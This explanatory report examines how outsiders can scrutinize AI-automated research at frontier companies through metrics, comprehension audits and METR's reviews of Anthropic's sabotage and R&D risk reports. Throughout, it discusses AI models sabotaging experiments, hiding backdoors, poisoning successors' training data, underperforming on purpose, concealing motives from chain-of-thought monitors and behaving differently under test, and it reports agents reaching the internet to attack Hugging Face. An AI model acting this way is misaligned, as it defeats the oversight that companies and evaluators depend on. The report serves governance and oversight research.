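# How outside experts can scrutinize automated research inside AI companies

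## Automated AI research and why outsiders cannot see it

Companies that develop advanced AI increasingly use their own models to do the research that leads to the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose the ideas to test. The extent of this automation matters to outsiders because it could change how fast AI improves and how well anyone controls it, but a few firms hold nearly all the evidence. Outsiders can get a partial view in several ways. Experts review companies' reports on their own risks, test unreleased models under supervision, or work temporarily inside the company. Employees can report concerns through whistleblower channels, and government officials can sometimes require access.

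### How companies build a model, and who does the work

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, engineers run a process that adjusts those numbers until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) writes that this stage could plausibly cost a billion dollars for the newest models. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems or jobs in a simulated computer environment, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Along the way, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test them for ability and for dangerous behavior. The company may release the model after these stages,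 or may never release it.

People used to do nearly all the work around these stages. The research group Epoch AI sorts that work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing it, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing results and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies this scheme to the company's coding agents, models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. In January 2026 the agents mostly produced research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of output.

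By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, it had used less agent work than human work. The company also said it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Running time is a poor measure of results, though, because an agent can spend hours on something useless. People also still steer the agents, and they intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

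Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives similar figures for the company. As of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic also published an experiment in which agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

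In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of all its research (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been under 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude worked at least as a collaborator on over 90% of the research and did none of it fully autonomously. IT之家 also reported that Claude itself rated how automated each task was.

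### What the terms mean

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, from writing code to proposing and running experiments. It comes in degrees. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls research automation "AI R&D automation".

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work. AISI describes it as the full automation of AI research, without human intervention, and Anthropic says it has not reached that point. Some people use the phrase more loosely. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger as saying that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already here, and notes that OpenAI says its model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself. Because the loose sense covers a programmer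 using a good coding assistant, readers who see the phrase in a company announcement should check which sense the company means.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before any public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The paper is the fullest early treatment of the subject and comes from Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models. It notes that the internal version may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the one customers get, and that a small group of people, or other AI systems, may have privileged access to it. The company can also use it for its most valuable work, above all AI research.

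### Why the public sees so little

AI companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, reached that conclusion after an expert workshop in July 2025, and Anthropic's chart of code output lists internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its launch. Stix and colleagues expected the gap between internal use and public release to widen. A company that automates its researchers automates its scarcest and most expensive labor, and the resulting lead compounds, so it has a motive to withhold its best system from customers, possibly for as long as the system is in service.

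Researchers in the field disagree about whether AI companies will keep models that can do AI research to themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced research abilities for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models able to do AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest said it depends. Those who expected secrecy pointed to competitive advantage and to scarce computing power, which may earn companies more when used for research than for serving customers. Ten interviewees mentioned financial pressure to release models, since companies need revenue and investors,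 and a model nobody can buy brings in neither.

Outsiders cannot judge how far a company has automated its research from published benchmarks alone. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, and the scores that outsiders can check are mostly for models already on sale. Even a perfect score for an unreleased model would leave out facts that matter here, such as how many copies of the model the company runs and which decisions it hands over to them. Anthropic concedes that showing how AI affects AI development requires direct evidence from inside companies.

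Companies mostly provide that evidence voluntarily. CSET called the supply "patchy" and noted that the early transparency laws do not focus on research automation. Disclosure has improved a lot since then, and Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's September post as unusually granular. But the post was voluntary, and in it OpenAI argued that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. A company that discloses voluntarily also decides what to count. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll, 130 of its research staff estimated their output at a median of about four times what it would be without AI, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high. Anthropic deserves credit for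 these caveats, but outsiders cannot work out the right figure without the underlying records.

### Why a test before release comes too late

For years, outside scrutiny of AI mostly meant testing a finished model shortly before its public release. That makes sense when the danger is that customers might misuse the model, for instance to get help with a weapon. It works much less well for harm that arises while the company is still building the model.

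The most obvious problem is that release tests come late. By the time one begins, the model may have spent weeks or months writing code and running experiments on the company's own machines, and a model that the company never releases may never be tested this way. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself". In the best-known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal environment reached the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026).

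Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a system for scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, before they put it to work internally. Testing earlier would help, but it would still examine only the model and leave out the process around it. AISI points out that as AI systems take over more of the research, each generation has more influence on the next. Suppose an earlier model wrote the training code, picked the data and graded the results for its successor. If the earlier model had a hidden flaw or a hidden aim, a tester would look for signs of it in the records of what that model did and who checked it. A tester who receives only the finished successor has none of these records.

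The speed of automated research makes it even harder for outsiders to scrutinize. Tests take time to design and run, and AISI warns that faster research could outpace efforts to measure capabilities and develop safeguards. Outsiders who examine a company only once per release would then have an outdated picture of its research.

### The case for outside scrutiny, and the main doubt

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research estimates that the number of top human researchers driving the biggest innovations in AI today is perhaps only in the "double digits". A company with models as capable as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies. If each generation of models then designed a better one, the company could pull far ahead of everyone else, a scenario that researchers call an intelligence explosion.

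Humans would also oversee less of the work. Piper argues that there is not enough human attention to watch the number of agents that companies plan to run, so people will read reports that AI systems wrote about the work of other AI systems. Some of this has already happened. According to IT之家, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for a further check, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement.

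Another concern is the concentration of power. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could use an internal system to gain decisive economic or political advantages before any government noticed, and that this could eventually harm democratic institutions. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed raised concentrated power and hidden progress more often than any other concern. Almost all of them favored transparency measures, but they split over whether regulators should set firm limits. Only 25 of the 182 people invited volunteered, and some were recruited because they had published on the subject, so their views may not be typical of the field.

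Despite this alarm, Stix and colleagues proposed a modest remedy. They asked companies to set up internal oversight boards and rules on who may use which system, draw up emergency plans with governments, and share key safety information with selected recipients, naming cleared staff and government agencies. They barely mention independent evaluators who publish their findings, who are central to much of the later debate.

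The main doubt about this picture is that research automation may run into bottlenecks. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Agents that do 90% of the research ten times faster would speed up the whole about fivefold, and even infinitely fast agents doing that 90% could not speed it up more than tenfold. Anthropic has already found that human code review is a bottleneck now that there is so much more code. Computing power may be another, since coming up with experiments faster does not reduce the number of chips needed to run them.

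How much this constraint matters depends on whether the remaining human share of the work keeps shrinking, and much of that share is judgment about what to try next. Anthropic tested models' judgment on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed the models only the work up to that point, and a separate Claude that could see how things turned out compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. These results show that models have improved at correcting a session that has gone wrong, but they are rather weak evidence that a model could set a research agenda.

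CSET's workshop produced no consensus on whether automating AI research would make progress accelerate or level off, and in the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with no sign yet of a bottleneck. The dispute is now about how far the acceleration will go, and CSET cautions that new data may not settle even that, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Both sides would still need to see companies' internal records, because a bottleneck would show up there first.

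Outside experts who are given access are not guaranteed the freedom to report what they find. Anthropic, for example, redacted part of METR's study. The arrangements below differ as much in what outsiders can report as in what they can see.

| Arrangement | Who looks | At what | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a risk report | Outside experts | The company's written argument about how dangerous its models are, including in internal use | The company publishes the report; reviewers may publish their assessment, sometimes after redactions |
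| Supervised access | Evaluators, including government institutes | Models or records that the company selects, on its conditions | The evaluator, within the agreed terms |
| Embedded evaluator | An evaluator who works inside the company for a period | Some internal systems, and what staff explain | The evaluator, often after the company checks for confidential material |
| Whistleblower channel | A regulator or other recipient whom an employee alerts | Whatever the employee has come across at work | The recipient; contracts and law limit what the employee may say |
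| Government powers of access | Officials | Whatever the law entitles them to demand | The government, which may keep the findings secret |

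## What outsiders would need to measure

AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to company statements that Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Coding is only one part of AI research, so outsiders can't infer much from this figure about how much faster the research goes. The figure also doesn't measure whether anyone still understands and checks the code.

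### How much a partial speed-up is worth

Suppose AI makes 60% of a company's research work five times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. In a project that used to take 100 days, 60 of the days would shrink to 12 and the other 40 would remain. The project would take 52 days, making it about 1.9 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, those 40 days would cap the speed-up at 2.5 times, however fast AI makes the rest.

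The 60% has to be a share of working time, not a share of the code. If coding takes up a third of the time and AI writes 90% of the code, AI has taken over roughly 30% of the work, and even if it wrote that code instantly, the whole project would go only about 1.4 times faster. New tasks also reduce the gain. If people need ten extra days to check what the AI produced, the 100-day project takes 62 days instead of 52. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on CSET's workshop, describes a future in which researchers repeatedly find that further progress needs some new kind of work that AI cannot yet do, so people stay central even if research moves very fast.

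When most research work is already automated, automating a little more can speed it up a great deal. If agents are a hundred times faster than people, automating 90% of the work makes the whole about 9 times faster, and automating 99% makes it about 50 times faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single human task, such as setting the direction of research, could limit its pace. Research could then speed up dramatically once AI takes over that task, while most of the company's figures barely change. Outsiders therefore need to know which tasks people still do, as well as how much of the work.

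### What experiments can show

Chan and colleagues, several of them from the policy research organization GovAI, propose 14 metrics and sort them by whether a company would gather them through experiments, staff surveys, records of daily operations, or facts about the organization. Some track how much of the research AI does. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means that people understand the research process and use that understanding to control it, for instance by checking results for errors. Automation could widen the gap if agents produce work faster than people can review it, or if a company employs fewer reviewers. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can watch them around the clock in a way that no employee would accept.

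The most familiar measurements are experiments in which testers give a model research tasks, such as reproducing a published paper, and compare its results with those of people working alone and people working with AI. Good results give early warning of automation, because a model usually has to be able to do a job before a company hands it over. But the tasks are tidier than real research, and models soon reach the maximum score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models for METR and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

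A company can also measure progress directly, by working out how much less computing power it needs each year to reach the same score. If it needs half as much, its methods have become twice as efficient. AI may account for only part of that gain, because better data and larger training runs can produce the same result. METR tried to determine AI's share of the pace of progress inside one company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

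The remaining two experiments concern oversight. In one, the company tells a model to sabotage experiments or tamper with test results in a sealed copy of its research environment, and records what share of the attempts its monitoring catches. In the other, testers look for models that misbehave without being told to. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior, so good results here may overstate how well they behave outside tests.

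### Why researchers' own estimates are weak evidence

Surveys take little effort, and companies already run them. They ask staff how many hours a week AI saves them, or whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. If a company broke the answers down by team, it could also see whether safety research was speeding up as much as the work on making models more capable. Safety research may be speeding up less, because success in it is harder to measure, which may make it harder to automate.

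People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a randomized trial that METR published in 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random for each task. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took about 20% longer when they could use the tools. Yet after the trial they still estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster.

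The slowdown result is out of date and isn't a sound measure of current tools. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but decided to redesign it because the data had become unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They are presumably the people who gain most from it, so the trial probably understated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up, and it couldn't time tasks properly when a developer ran several agents at once. Because the tools have become so useful, it is now hard to run a clean experiment that could correct the surveys.

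Surveys that ask staff about their productivity would also miss any loss of understanding or skill from using AI, which staff may not notice themselves. Bodkin and colleagues cite more recent randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster.

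Survey answers can also be too low. Chan and colleagues point out that people who have grown used to the tools expect more of them, and that researchers may leave out a task once AI does all of it, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. Anthropic's poll of its research staff, which had a median answer of about four times, could be too high or too low. Even a correct estimate of personal output would not show how fast the company's research advances, because of the bottlenecks described earlier.

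A narrower survey would probably be more useful. Each time a company made a major decision, such as launching a training run or dividing computing power among teams, the people responsible would record what AI contributed, including whether it drafted the options or supplied the analysis, and whether they adopted its recommendation more or less unchanged. People can answer questions about a recent event better than questions about their own speed. They may still understate AI's role to protect their reputations, and Chan and colleagues expect companies to treat the answers as highly sensitive.

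### Records of the daily work

A company could avoid relying on memory by having software log what is on researchers' screens and sort their time into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, instructing agents and reviewing the agents' work. A growing share of time spent instructing and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation. In the example above, the work that AI cannot speed up would grow from 40% of the project's time to 77%, or 40 days out of 52. The log would also show how many hours go into oversight, but it could not distinguish careful reading from scrolling. It would miss thinking done away from the computer, and a change in company priorities could shift the figures without any change in automation. Employees may also object to having their screens monitored.

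Defects are a more direct sign of whether oversight works. The company would take a random sample of its agents' work, including code changes, analyses of experiments and logs of monitored training runs. For each item, it would record whether and how closely a person reviewed it, what defects were found, how serious they were, and whether they were found before or after the work went into use. A rise in defects would suggest that the oversight gap is growing. If the level of review had stayed the same, it would suggest that the agents' work needs more checking than before. However, a company can count only the defects it finds. Its checks were developed to catch human mistakes and may miss the kinds that AI makes, and a company that stopped looking for defects would have few to report. Companies may also define a review differently, from a glance to a full inspection.

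The third kind of record covers subversion: real cases in which an AI system tried to undermine the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding a backdoor in the company's software. For each case, the company would record the model, the task, how much freedom the model had, how staff discovered the attempt and how much damage it could have done. The company would also judge whether the model was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions, which is often hard to tell. A rising count would mean that the research needs closer oversight, even if the company stopped every attempt, unless the count rose only because monitoring improved. The count could also fall because models got better at hiding their attempts.

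The staged sabotage tests described earlier would help outsiders estimate how many real attempts there were, including those that monitoring missed. If a company's monitoring caught half of the staged attempts and ten real ones, the total number of real attempts might be closer to twenty. This estimate assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as staged ones, and there is no particular reason to think they are.

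### Money, chips and permissions

The organizational metrics come from records that companies mostly keep already. One is the share of research spending that goes on computing:

computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

As AI takes over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to chips, so a rise in computing's share of spending could be a sign of automation. It could just as well mean that the company has started a larger training run or wasted money. The share also changes with prices. If a company spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else, the share is 80%. If the price of computing then rises by a quarter, the share goes up to 83%, even though nobody at the company works any differently.

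How a company uses its computing power is more informative. Chan and colleagues would split it among training, experiments, evaluation, running models for the company's own staff, and serving customers. If the company's own use of its models grew faster than its customers' use, that would point to automation, since general growth could not explain the difference. The split can still mislead, because more efficient models do the same research on fewer chips, and a surge in customer demand would make internal use look small. Companies guard these figures closely because competitors could infer a firm's resources and strategy from them. In 2024, many stopped disclosing even the computing power used for pretraining.

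Headcount is a poor measure of research automation. Automation may eventually shrink research teams, but until it is complete, each researcher may become more valuable, so a company could automate most of its research while still hiring.

Permission lists are probably the most useful of these measures for the effort they take. A company would write down which actions its AI systems may take, such as changing software in active use, starting a training run or opening sensitive data, and what human approval each one requires. Any company that uses agents has to make these decisions anyway. If the list of actions that need no approval grew longer, AI would be doing more on its own and the need for oversight would probably have grown. However, practice can drift from the written rules if staff grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. More permissions may also be reasonable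 if the systems have become much more reliable, so an outsider would want to see the defect records alongside the list.

The operational and organizational figures all describe automation that has already happened. Companies would also collect most of these figures themselves, and a company that feared government intervention might understate how much it had automated. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organizations run the surveys and corroborate other results, and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Outsiders can roughly estimate headcount and computing use from public sources alone, but they can estimate little that bears on oversight.

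### Testing whether anyone understands the work

None of these metrics has a threshold that requires someone to act. Bodkin and colleagues raise this objection to Chan's list, and in October 2026 they proposed comprehension audits as a remedy. An auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible for it to explain it. If they couldn't, the company would stop building on it until they could.

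The audit works like the oral defense of a thesis. Auditors, preferably outsiders with months of access to the company, choose a unit of work such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. They study it before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody can cram. The team answers questions for up to about ninety minutes without help from AI. Someone on the team has to know thoroughly how the work is designed, how the software behaves and why the team made its main choices, and someone has to be familiar with the findings and the analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the field can do that reliably.

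The team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. If it fails, the company must pause every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back the affected releases. Teams can appeal, and managers must not punish individuals for a poor result.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of the work would fail, and 90 if only one piece in twenty would. Random audits are therefore good at catching a general loss of understanding, but they would probably miss the one badly understood experiment that might matter most, unless the auditors have other clues about where to look.

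The case for the audits rests partly on AI researchers' accounts of their own habits. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also analyzed code changes in 2,135 public software projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate where there were traces of AI use, and to 46% elsewhere. About 80% of changes without detected AI use got some human review throughout the period. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, mostly through automated tools, the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from about half to under 30%.

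This is suggestive, but comments per line are a rough measure of attention, since AI may write longer code. Open-source projects also differ from projects inside a leading AI company, and the detection methods miss much AI use, which makes it harder to compare the two groups.

No company has tried a comprehension audit. In the proposed pilot, two outside auditors would carry out 22 audits over about three months, using roughly 1,000 hours of their own time and 150 hours of the staff's. If they found no problems, it could be because the staff understand their work or because the audit does not detect ignorance, and the pilot's results would not show which. The auditors might also depend on the company for money or access, which would give them a reason to be lenient.

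A more basic objection is that human understanding is the bottleneck companies hope to remove. Some researchers want to automate AI research completely and let AI review the work of AI. Bodkin and colleagues answer that even these researchers admit that making this safe is an unsolved problem, and that people should have to understand the work until someone makes a strong case that it is safe without them. That seems right as long as human review is meant to be one of the safeguards, because approval from someone who does not understand the work protects nobody. But passing an audit would not make the research safe, since a team can fully understand an experiment that is dangerous.

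### What the companies already publish

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI, where Ho proposed a new way to track research automation in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. (O\*NET is the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks.) On this scale, Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August. A person therefore approved that work, but as Bodkin and colleagues note, the definition does not require that person to understand it.

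Besides the figures on coding agents described earlier, OpenAI publishes some on its contributors' productivity and the speed of its experiments. It also reports how often agents succeed and how often people intervene, broken down by task length. Of these figures, the intervention rate comes closest to measuring oversight, but it could fall either because the agents had improved or because people had stopped checking their work. A person may also intervene only because the program crashed, without having read any of the code.

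Neither company has set a level at which any of these figures would make it slow down or add safeguards. Both companies' safety policies do include capability thresholds, which Chan and colleagues described in March. Anthropic's threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold was a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Someone still has to judge whether a model has reached these thresholds, and neither company has said which of its published figures would determine that.

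### Which indicators to collect first

Participants in CSET's workshop also ranked indicators, and Toner and colleagues mark three as both especially valuable and especially easy to collect: how long a task AI can complete (measured by how long it would take a person), how fast AI research itself is advancing, and what researchers at the companies say about their work. METR's trial gives reason to doubt the third, and Toner and colleagues concede that such impressions sometimes mislead. But they value them for showing which parts of the work still need a person, which researchers can describe even if they can't say how much faster AI has made it.

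CSET also rated the size and difficulty of the tasks that companies give to AI as especially valuable to measure, though harder to collect. It divides research into levels that rise from engineering through experiments and new ideas to strategy. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warned that evidence from those levels might arrive only shortly before AI research became fully automated. How quickly AI advances through the lower levels may be the best available sign of how close that point is.

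The two bodies differ mainly in emphasis. Most of CSET's indicators concern ability and speed, while AISI is at least as concerned with control. AISI stresses in its primer that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI also worries that safeguards will fall behind, and CSET's list has no separate indicator for this. Of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, the survey of major decisions and the permission lists bear most directly on who is in control. Team-by-team surveys would give a first idea of whether safety work is keeping up.

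## Outside reviews of a company's own risk report

Anthropic includes some of these measurements in its risk reports, where it argues how dangerous its models are. In the lightest form of outside scrutiny, an evaluator checks a company's argument against evidence that the public can't see. The evaluator doesn't need to work on site or even have access to the model. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports this way at least five times since October 2025.

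### How a review works

METR first reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, which the company defines as harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developers' intentions, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model quietly doing poor work on safety research or poisoning its successors' training data. It concluded that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide what it had done on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

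According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review began on August 20, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of the report. The team saw the full text and the redactions planned for the public version, and could question Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also shared samples of test data and a draft critique by one of its internal teams, and let METR ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen when testing an early checkpoint of Opus 4.

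METR then sent written questions, including a checklist of assumptions for the company to confirm. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication METR had interviewed only one person, which is too few to be much of a check, though that person's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

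Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several drafts. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published one listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues. Anthropic checked the review for confidential material before publication and changed nothing. Readers could not tell from the public version of Anthropic's report what kind of information had been cut. METR told them it was mostly technical details of how Anthropic trains its models, and judged the cuts reasonable.

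METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic's argument that a deceptive model would almost certainly reveal its hidden motives somewhere, because concealing them would require planning the deception without putting any of the reasoning into words. METR thought that training could have taught Opus 4 not to write about such motives, and perhaps to recognize a test without reasoning about it. It still considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

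### The assumption checklist

A reviewer who works from documents has to take a lot on trust, and the checklist makes the company commit itself on those points. METR introduced it when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, and wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. For each assumption, the company states whether it can confirm it and briefly explains why. METR asked Anthropic about these, in slightly condensed form:

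- Nobody trained or modified the model in a way that would quietly lower its measured ability to act autonomously or do AI research.
- The model has no unusual features that METR doesn't know about, such as a scratchpad that many copies share or the ability to keep learning while in use.
- The model does not do enough hidden computation between one visible piece of text and the next to reason about complex matters, such as how to underperform on purpose.
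- The company knows of no reason why the chain of thought would look misleadingly clear or innocent. It did not alter or summarize the text, train it to please human readers, or penalize the model for writing about deception or cheating.
- Staff never saw the model underperform on purpose or try to mislead its testers, even at earlier checkpoints, and they ran monitoring that should have caught this.
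- METR's access, which includes the raw chain of thought, is good enough to get roughly the best performance that the company has seen, and no special tools or settings would unlock more.
- The company knows of no other reason to distrust the test results, and has held back nothing that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

If any of these is false, other evidence loses much of its value. For instance, if a company has penalized a model for writing about cheating, a chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating may show only that the model learned not to mention it.

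The checklist exposed an error by Anthropic on this point. The company first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the risk report.

METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers know the questions but mostly don't know which assumptions the company confirmed. METR asked the company to let Anthropic employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew one was false could object.

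### The survey of 16 employees

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

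This was not accurate. Five of the 16 had at first chosen an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it counted the missing answer as a no. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, the correct result was fifteen noes after follow-up and one person who had not answered.

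Even a correct count would have been weak evidence, because the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at zero, so sixteen such answers can't show that a risk is very low.

The survey's wording was also leading. Its title and opening line told staff it would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and the table with the crucial question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw summaries of those exchanges and saw no reason to think anyone had been strongly pressured. Still, if a company rechecks only the alarming answers, its corrections will almost always make the model look safer. METR also doubted that staff could answer such questions accurately,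 because developers in its earlier trial had badly misjudged their own speed.

METR's more basic objection was to Anthropic's argument that research automation posed little risk because the model could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction, and that progress might then become dramatically faster without full automation. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as work on biological weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

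METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. If a company kept a model to itself, there would be no public track record, and METR could run its own tests only if the company let it. A weak argument in the risk report would therefore matter much more.

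METR expected Anthropic to correct the report in response by stating that one respondent had never directly answered and by describing the assumed improvements as "modest", as the survey had. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed these corrections. The larger objections appear in both. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently the company turns computing power into better models.

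### Anthropic's thresholds for automated research

In the survey, Anthropic asked about replacing an entry-level researcher. The threshold that Chan and colleagues described in March concerned the pace of progress. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists another update. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the policy now gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is to build a model that could replace the company's entire research staff, including engineers, at a competitive cost. The other is for AI capabilities to improve twice as fast, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline.

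The second test requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. This should prevent a recovery from a slow year from counting as a doubling. Automation, as opposed to new staff or more chips, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must be likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling each researcher's output is not enough. The policy also lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed.

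METR calls this an early warning threshold. Crossing it commits Anthropic to plans for closer oversight, but does not mean that a catastrophe is likely. The company intends to record critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and concerning behavior by human or AI insiders. It also plans more ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models have harmful aims. It has not committed to the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry.

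### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

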